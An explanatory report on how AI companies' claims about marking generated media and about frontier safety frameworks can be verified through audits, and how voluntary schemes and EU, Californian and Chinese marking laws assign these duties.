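# Verifying AI companies' provenance and safety measures: independent audits and legal duties

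## What is to be verified, and what an audit is

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public claims about their own conduct, and most people who rely on those claims cannot check them. A provider, a company that offers an AI system for generating media, may say that it marks everything the system produces so that others can trace it. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models, may say that it tests those models for dangerous abilities and keeps them under control. OpenAI and Google are both. Other fields usually address this problem through audits, in which outside experts examine company accounts, food supply chains or consumer products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems receive less rigorous scrutiny. They define frontier models as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.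 Several US state laws instead define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

### One image, from creation to reposting

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded railway station, downloads the file and posts it on a social network. A stranger then posts a screenshot of it elsewhere. A provenance measure is any means of showing where such a picture came from.

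The simplest provenance measure is a visible label, such as a logo or a line of text on the picture, which anyone can read without software. According to OpenAI's help page of August 2026, ChatGPT adds one when the user asks for it. Cropping removes the label, and anybody can paste the same logo onto a genuine photograph. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) therefore regard visible labels as useful for setting norms among honest users but weak against dishonest ones.

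Content Credentials are a signed record that normally travels inside the file and follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When the picture is ready, the provider's software states in the record which tool made it, when, and that the tool was an AI system. The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture even slightly, and signs the whole record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody later changes the picture or the statements, the hash no longer matches and the checking software reports it. A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not that the station really flooded.

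The record's weakness is that it can be lost, because it is stored alongside the pixels rather than in them. Some social networks strip it during upload, often by accident, and a screenshot doesn't include it because the screenshot is a new file.

A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that software can detect. OpenAI watermarks its images with SynthID, a Google DeepMind system described in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). An encoder program changes the finished picture too slightly for the eye to notice, and a decoder program later finds the changes without needing the original. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID. The signal may well survive uploading and screenshots, though heavy compression, cropping or editing can degrade it and a skilled adversary can remove it. The watermark also carries far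 less information than Content Credentials do.

Watermark detection is probabilistic. When Gowal and colleagues compared several systems, they set each decoder to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which means it would wrongly flag about a thousand of every million unmarked images.

Providers can also combine the two techniques by keeping a copy of the signed record in an online database and putting a reference number for it in the watermark, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* page explains. Young and colleagues worked out what a checker could then conclude. If the social network stripped the record but left the pixels unchanged, the stored hash still matches, and the checker can name the source with high confidence. After the screenshot, the hash no longer matches, and the checker can report only that someone has modified the picture, and with low confidence.

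A provider log is the company's own record of what its system has produced. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) discusses a version in which the provider stores every output and compares a questioned file with the stored ones. The comparison can use a fingerprint, a code computed from the picture that stays the same under minor edits. The file needs no embedded mark and only has to resemble the original. But different pictures can share a fingerprint, so a person should confirm important matches. Outsiders also depend on the company to keep the log and answer queries. The final EU code of practice on marking makes fingerprints and logs optional supplements, according to the law firm Freshfields.

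A detector is a tool that reports whether a file carries a given provider's signal. Anyone can upload the stranger's screenshot to OpenAI's public detector, which searches for a SynthID watermark or a C2PA record associated with OpenAI. A hit links the picture to OpenAI's tools but doesn't show who made it or whether anyone has edited it since. A miss proves much less, because the picture may be older than the watermark or may have lost its signals. It may also come from another company's system, since a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, as Srinivasan points out. Some other programs guess from visual traces whether AI made a picture. Gowal and colleagues consider these generally less reliable, and even a correct guess doesn't identify the system that made the picture.

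### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and reduces severe risks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025.

In most of these frameworks, the developer describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which that danger becomes serious, and runs evaluations to see whether a model has reached it. Reaching the threshold triggers stronger protection. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits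 not to release such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

All twelve frameworks include safeguards for released models, and eleven include security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. Tests that fail to do this can place a dangerous model below every threshold.

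Safety measures are what a developer does under its framework, including tests, safeguards, security, incident reporting and internal controls such as deciding who may approve a release. Many of the commitments were still voluntary when the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) surveyed them in November 2025, and many are vague. OpenAI, for example, does not quantify "sufficiently minimize". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviewed the fuller frameworks that five leading companies had since published and found that they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

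### Disclosure, evaluation, verification, audit, certification

People often use terms such as "disclosure", "evaluation" and "verification" interchangeably, and Bogen warns in *Assessing AI* (2025) that such terms risk losing their meaning. Suppose a developer states that, before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help build biological weapons. The test is an evaluation because it measures what the model can do. Publishing the results is disclosure. Verification means confirming a particular claim, for example by using dated logs to establish that the test took place before the release and on the version the public received.

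In an audit, the auditor gathers evidence about the company being audited, the auditee, and judges how far it meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, specifies that the requirements must exist before the audit begins, so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information. This rule also makes it harder to change the requirements to suit the findings.

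Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or company meets the requirements. ISO/IEC calls the statement a declaration if the company issues it about itself. Accreditation is an independent statement that the certifying body is competent and impartial. C2PA already runs a certification programme for marking, which checks whether products that write or read Content Credentials follow the standard and lists those that do.

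The terms for who does the checking are more confusing. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a first-party check is one that a company performs on itself, even through an outside consultant it controls. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the company and has no such interest.

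Writers on AI often classify auditors instead by whether they have a contract with the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies an independent firm hired by the developer as a second party, and *AI auditing* (2024) classifies it as an "internal" auditor, both because of the contract. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classifies the same firm as an "external" auditor, as distinct from a third party, which the developer has not hired. Under the definitions in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), the firm is a third party. A law or press release that promises a "third-party audit" therefore establishes little unless it specifies who controls the auditor and what the auditor may see.

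For AI companies, the most useful definition of a third-party audit is a check of a company's claims or compliance against a stated standard by an outsider with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing similarly. The auditor can have a contract with the company, and may even need one in practice, since auditors without one typically struggle to get the information they need.

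### The four parts of a working check

Any design for checking AI companies needs a duty or claim to check, a standard that a company could fail, a checker with access to the evidence, and a consequence that depends on the result. For the railway picture, the duty might be to mark every image. The standard might be that the provider's detector still finds the mark in 95 of 100 pictures after a social network has compressed them. Without such a threshold, a provider could still claim that it marks its images even if the mark vanished from half of all uploads. A laboratory with an ordinary account and use of the detector could run the test, and a regulator could fine the provider for failing it.

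Safety claims are especially prone to this weakness. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system", which an auditor could confirm while learning almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to check companies against the law and good industry practice as well as the companies' own promises.

The checker could be a hired firm, a regulator, or an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. A bad result might lead to a penalty, while a good one might lower a company's insurance premiums or qualify it for a safe harbour, which is legal protection for meeting a stated condition, such as passing an audit.

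### Evidence outside and inside the company

Marking and safety differ most in where the evidence lies. Outsiders can largely test marking with what a customer already has. They can generate pictures, pass them through social networks and run the results through a detector, or they can collect pictures that other people have posted. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 posted images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 model, without using internal documents. OpenAI's detector found a SynthID watermark in 36 of them (18%) and in none of the non-AI images. The low figure is poor evidence that the watermark is fragile, because most of the pictures came from before or during the period when the watermark was introduced.

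Such tests depend on the provider opening its detector to outsiders. In October 2025, Google's service for checking SynthID images was available only to trusted testers. Providers have some reason for caution, since a public detector can help people defeat a watermark. Outside tests also cannot show whether a provider's log is complete.

Outsiders can verify much less about safety measures. Someone who asks a public chatbot for help with a weapon and is refused learns that a safeguard worked once. Public testing is still useful, because a successful attempt would refute a claim that the safeguard always works. But a refusal does not show what the model could do without the safeguard, which is what most capability thresholds concern. To test that, an evaluator needs a version with few safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Outsiders cannot check other claims through the product at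 all, such as claims about who can copy the model weights or whether a safety team's objections reached the board.

Auditors of safety measures may need computing records, board minutes and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important, partly because developers may use some dangerous systems only internally and publish less to avoid helping criminals. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer gives.

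### From the 2023 commitments to the laws of 2026

In the summer of 2023, major AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to let users know when content is AI-generated. The first safety framework appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks. Twelve existed by December 2025, when METR compared them. By then, California had passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Binding rules on marking AI-generated content followed in August 2026. Providers' duties under California's AI Transparency Act began that month, according to Young and colleagues. The EU's duties began on 2 August, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated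 Content* page.

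## Judging whether voluntary promises are kept

Before these laws applied, marking and safety testing depended largely on the companies' own promises, and much of it still does. The case against relying on such promises is that even a sincere company has financial reasons to do less than it promised, and outsiders may never notice.

### Costs, rivals and hidden quality

Marking images as AI-generated takes engineering time and may drive away customers who want pictures with no sign of AI in them. Much of the benefit goes to people who aren't the provider's customers, such as a newspaper reader who isn't fooled by a fake photo of a flood. Similarly, a developer that spends another month testing a model loses a month of sales, but most of the people the testing might protect from a biological attack will never be its customers.

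Some of the benefit returns to the industry, because people who trust AI companies more will probably use their products more. But each provider shares the benefit of its marking with its rivals. Suppose ten providers compete, and marking costs each of them $10 million a year. Each provider that marks raises public trust by an amount worth $3 million to every provider, including itself. If all ten mark, each receives $30 million in benefits and ends up $20 million ahead. A provider that quietly stops saves $10 million and loses only $3 million, so it ends up $27 million ahead, while the other nine fall to $17 million. All ten have the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, none of them gains anything.

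With these invented figures, a provider that stops marking its output gains $7 million. If outsiders catch only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $70 million to make stopping unprofitable.

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, expect such incentives to produce marking that appears more effective than it is. A company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark without giving technical details or letting anyone test it. Letting outsiders test the watermark is harder, because the company must either accept the risks of a public detector, including forged marks, or build a secure system for deciding who may check. The first company to mark its output strictly may also lose users to competitors that don't. Nemecek and colleagues reason from incentives and don't measure how many users a company would lose.

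Providers also have a selfish reason to mark their output. AI models can get worse when developers train them on AI-generated material, so a company that gathers training data from the web benefits from recognising what its own models produced. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) suggests this is one reason the companies that mark images often also run a social network or search engine. Companies are therefore likely to adopt the measures that are cheap or useful to them and neglect the rest.

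Outsiders also can't see the quality of a company's work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists adverse selection and moral hazard among the obstacles to self-regulation. Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a voluntary scheme because membership makes them look like the other members. Moral hazard occurs when a company that has joined appears to comply but skips the costly work. For example, a provider whose watermark is lost under compression can make the same public claims as one whose watermark survives.

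Competition has already led one company to drop a prominent safety promise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had committed in its safety framework to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the world might end up less safe. That may well be true, and Anthropic changed its framework openly, but anyone who had relied on the promise had no way to enforce it.

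In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers also cited the February decision. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Some signatories were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so they probably agree more in their criticism of Anthropic than on what it should do instead.

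### What companies could show for their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on their promises to the White House. Fifteen had signed in 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments covered subjects such as testing by outsiders, the security of model weights, and marking AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording directly from the commitments. One indicator was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats.

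The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company received a point only if its documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 4 (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies.

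Marking received the highest score of the eight commitments, at 92%. That figure is misleading because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. But the researchers were scoring documents, so a provider could earn these points by convincingly describing a watermark and a detector, whether or not the watermark survived an upload.

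Security of model weights scored lowest. The abstract gives an average of 17% and the main text gives 22.9%, but the individual company results support the lower figure. Eleven companies met none of the three indicators, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each. The remaining two, Google and Amazon, scored above zero but below those three, so they must have met one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%.

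A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, and a detailed account of their security could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that every indicator had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which averaged 34%. A company that offers such rewards has strong reason to advertise them, yet half of the sixteen companies scored zero.

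Vague promises also made the scoring generous. The companies had committed to "protecting children" without saying what this involved. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they'd presumably have done this anyway to attract customers. Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with companies that hadn't signed.

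Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one from the prompt "A PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read each provider's documentation and any available code. The survey dates from before the EU's marking duties applied, so it is a baseline, not a test of compliance.

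The study found machine-readable marking in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), but five of those marked only some of their pictures. The most common method, used by 12 systems, was metadata that anyone can remove. Nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake. Five of the nine let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription, so four (8%) had a label that users couldn't remove.

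Eight of the ten systems run by the companies that had built the underlying models marked their pictures, but only 11 of the other 40 did. Many of those 40 were small apps and websites that used another company's model, and the developer's mark often didn't carry over to their pictures.

This largely explains why marking scored 84% in one study and 38% in the other. Most of the large companies that had made promises adopted some marking, but someone who wanted an unmarked picture could use an app whose owner had promised nothing. The 38% is uncertain because Rijsbosch and colleagues could have missed watermarks that providers kept secret. Some systems also had no download button, and saving pictures another way may have removed their metadata.

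### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

AI companies' voluntary promises are recent, but other industries have made similar ones before. In the 1980s public opinion turned against American chemical companies, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

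The programme contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One of its codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members described its enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

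King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. American law requires factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, estimated what a plant of each size and type would normally release, and scored each plant on how far it was above or below that estimate.

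Firms that polluted more than usual for their sector were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. In the simpler statistical models, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms or plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant. None of the models showed members improving faster.

Over the same ten years, the industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half. That total on its own could have made the programme look like a success.

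Other explanations are possible. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier, or the programme may have improved things that emissions data don't capture, such as preparation for accidents. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to these companies. The study also covers only one industry.

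American nuclear power provides a contrast. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Its few members faced little competition, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox therefore suggest that self-regulation may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it.

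The chemical industry later moved in this direction. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective schemes discipline their members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

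In AI, as in the chemical industry, a few companies' mistakes can damage the reputation of all of them. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law already required every large chemical plant to report its emissions. But outsiders have no comparable figures for how often AI companies' safeguards fail, so a voluntary safety scheme could fall short for years before anyone could prove it.

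### The case for voluntary action

Voluntary commitments have advantages. Developers know their own systems better than regulators do and can change a safeguard faster than a legislature can change a law. Wang and colleagues note that companies can also try different ways of meeting a goal without worrying mainly about legal risk, and that the same commitments can apply in countries with very different laws. The first safety framework appeared about two years before California required such documents, so legislators had working examples to draw on.

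Some companies have also done a good deal. Google was watermarking its images at scale months before the marking duties in the EU and California began. OpenAI started adding Content Credentials metadata to its images in 2024, but the images still had no watermark when the Future of Life Institute compared companies in late 2025.

That changed on 19 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company had qualified under C2PA's conformance programme, which should make it easier for other platforms to read and preserve its records. It also added SynthID, a competitor's watermark, to its images and opened a preview of its public detector. In July it extended both to audio and let outside developers build the check into their own software. The detector gives outsiders a way to catch OpenAI's own failures, which a company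 that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to offer.

It's hard to tell how much of this was voluntary. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's marking duties began less than three months after OpenAI's announcement. A company that expects a legal duty may well act early and present the result as its own initiative.

OpenAI's treatment of text gives a clearer comparison. By 2024 the company had developed a text watermark but held it back while it researched alternatives. It was concerned that people could defeat the mark by tampering and that marking might stigmatize non-native English speakers. Both objections are reasonable. In October 2026 OpenAI nevertheless extended its provenance work to text in the EU, citing compliance with the AI Act. The company had acted on images before the legal duty began, but it acted on text, where it had doubts about the technique,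 only afterward and announced that change only for the EU.

### The White House Accord

The newest voluntary scheme in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Only five of the six companies were among the sixteen that had made the earlier White House commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, also among the sixteen, did not sign the accord.

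*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, but marking isn't one of them. The September text gave no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

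| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
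| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and oversee the repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This design improves on the original Responsible Care, which required no outside check, and on the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues criticized for having no way to monitor whether companies carried them out. The promise to hire an auditor is specific enough that outsiders should be able to tell in January whether a company has kept it, provided the company names the firm.

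What the auditor will do is much less certain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit so narrowly that it excludes the biggest risks. A superficial audit could then satisfy the promise as well as a thorough one.

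Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells this kind of assessment, and requirements for qualified assessors would probably bring it business. Another auditor also argues for rules in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). The summary of that commentary is open about the commercial motive, saying that a credible market protects auditors who do the work properly from "being undercut by those who don't". The auditors' interest is a reason for caution about the particular rules they propose, but the gap they describe is real, and the December commitments did nothing to close it.

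Each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards for its controls, so an auditor who starts work in early January may have nothing definite to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so one with undemanding standards could pass more easily than a stricter one. The accord commits the companies to meeting regularly to establish common standards, which might eventually solve this.

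Stan points out that there is no date for finishing an audit. The commitment on the board is also weaker than the others, because the companies only "will aim to" have a committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor's reports go to that committee, and neither Mascellino's account of the four layers nor the list of December commitments includes a duty to publish them. A company could receive a damning report and the public might never learn of it.

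A company that breaks these promises faces no legal penalty, since the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Rivals have some reason to watch one another, because a disaster at one could harm them all. But they can't easily see inside each other's laboratories, and a company that exposes a competitor risks being exposed in return.

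The government could still supply the threat that made self-regulation work in nuclear power. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and companies that don't expect regulation have less to fear from breaking their promises.

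Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It has wider international support but is looser, because its signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common risk limits. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not.

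## Writing a legal duty to mark synthetic media

Under voluntary schemes, each company decides what to mark and how well. Legislators who make marking a duty must decide this themselves, starting with who must do the marking. Three laws in force in December 2026 differ on these points.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) in 2024, then postponed it and widened its scope in 2025 through Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853). China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them alongside a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which contains the technical details.

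### Who has the duty

The provider is the obvious party to bear the duty, because it controls the software that makes the picture. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define a provider as anyone who offers an AI system on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge. The guidelines aren't binding, but national regulators will probably follow them. Under this definition, a start-up that sells an image app under its own brand is a provider even if the app runs on another company's model. Before the law applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the developer's mark often failed to carry over to such apps. The start-up may still rely on the developer's watermark, but it is now responsible if the watermark is missing.

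California's act covers only providers whose systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. The act tries to reach smaller providers through licence terms. A covered provider that licenses its system must contractually require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add a hidden mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A company whose app has 300,000 users would have a direct duty in the EU, but in California it would have only a contractual one, and only if it licensed its model from a covered provider.

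The three laws differ more over everyone else who handles the picture.

| Party | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must mark, whatever its size | Must mark if it has over 1 million monthly users | Must mark, whatever its size |
| Person or business using the system | Professional users must label deepfakes and some text | No duty to label | Anyone who posts generated content must declare it |
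| Social network or other platform | No duty, only encouragement | Large platforms must keep and show provenance data from 2027 | Must check files for marks and label what it finds |
| Site or shop offering AI systems | No separate duty | Hosting sites may not knowingly offer non-compliant systems from 2027 | App shops must check how an app labels its output |
| Camera maker | No duty for ordinary photographs | New devices must record provenance by default from 2028 | No duty |

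The EU calls professional users of AI deployers. An advertising agency that publishes the picture of the flooded railway station from the first section is a deployer and must tell viewers that AI made the picture. This applies even if the station doesn't exist, because the Commission counts a realistic picture of a place that could plausibly exist as a deepfake. The provider's invisible watermark isn't enough, since viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special software. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) explains that companies following the EU code put an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions. Obvious satire and art need only a discreet disclosure. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

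This duty does not apply to private individuals. Under Article 50, someone who makes the flood picture for fun and posts it to thousands of strangers does not have to label it, although the provider must still have marked the file. The exemption ends if the person regularly earns money from such posts.

The larger gap in the EU law is that it leaves out platforms. If a social network strips the Content Credentials from an upload, it removes a mark the provider was legally required to add, and Article 50 does not forbid this. The Commission says only that platforms are "strongly encouraged" to preserve marks. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation. Reading the marks could help them do so, but that duty is much less specific than a requirement to preserve marks.

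According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's AB 853 will require large online platforms to retain available provenance data, detect it and label the content accordingly. The act defines large platforms as those with more than two million monthly users.

China's law already requires the most of platforms. A platform must check each file's metadata for a mark and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected of being AI-generated. A screenshot of the railway picture would have lost the original's metadata, so unless the person posting it declared that AI made it, the platform would have to rely on other traces. Checking for these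 traces catches some pictures that the other two laws miss, but platforms will also wrongly label some genuine photographs as suspected.

### What the provider must mark

All three laws cover images, audio and video. The EU and Chinese laws also cover text, which California's leaves out. This explains why OpenAI could extend its provenance work to text in the EU alone.

Even so, the EU doesn't require providers to mark everything their systems produce. The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code, single words, short captions, and messages that only other machines will read. They also exclude some technical documents that stay inside a company. Live scenes in a video game may go unmarked if marking them isn't technically feasible and players know that AI is generating the scenes.

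Editing is harder to regulate. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts systems to the extent that they assist with "standard editing" or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. Under the guidelines, a provider doesn't have to mark a photograph if its software removed red-eye, blurred a face or added colour to a black-and-white image, but must mark it if the software removed a person in a way that changes the meaning. The guidelines also exempt translating an article, but not summarizing it.

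These examples are sensible but difficult to apply automatically. The same program may remove both dust spots and people, and it can't always detect whether a removal changes what a picture means. A cautious provider might mark every edited file to avoid a fine. Readers would then see an AI mark on many ordinary photographs and might learn to ignore it.

The laws also differ on whether people must be able to see the mark. The EU requires a machine-readable mark from the provider and leaves visible labels to the deployer. California requires a hidden disclosure in every covered file and makes providers offer users a visible one, which users can decline. The hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable.

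China requires both kinds of label by default. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A Chinese provider would therefore normally put the words on the railway picture, while a Californian provider would do so only if the user wanted them.

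### A technique or a result

A law can require a technique, such as signed metadata, or a result, such as a mark that survives compression. An inspector can quickly check whether a company has used a technique, but the technique may become obsolete. A requirement for a result can outlast any one technology, but it is only useful if the law says how good the result must be.

China's standard relies heavily on technical specifications. It prescribes what the metadata must contain, and it requires the text of a visible label on an image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shorter side. On an image measuring 1,500 by 1,000 pixels, the text must be at least 50 pixels high. Anyone can check whether a provider has met this requirement by measuring the text. But the measures encourage watermarks without requiring them, so a provider could comply fully with marks that someone could remove by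 taking a screenshot, which drops the metadata, and cropping out the label.

Article 50 instead requires a result. A provider's technical solutions must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. As the Commission's guidelines explain these tests, the provider of the railway picture would have to show four things:

- **Effectiveness:** people can use the detector to recognise that AI made the picture.
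- **Reliability:** the detector finds the mark in the original download and doesn't confuse other pictures with the provider's own.
- **Robustness:** it still does so after ordinary changes, such as compression, and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperability:** marks and detectors from different companies work together, so a newspaper doesn't need a separate procedure for each.

The provider has to meet these tests only as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as objective, so a small company can't argue that something is infeasible merely because it lacks the staff. But no company has to adopt a method that exists only in a laboratory.

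The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content of 10 June 2026, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, sets out the details. According to the code, no single technique currently passes all four tests for most content, so providers who sign it must apply both digitally signed metadata stating that AI made or altered the content and an invisible watermark. This applies to images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria, so the code comes close to choosing a technique.

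Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The code requires one in any passage longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). According to the code, the watermark may be less reliable in such passages than in very long ones.

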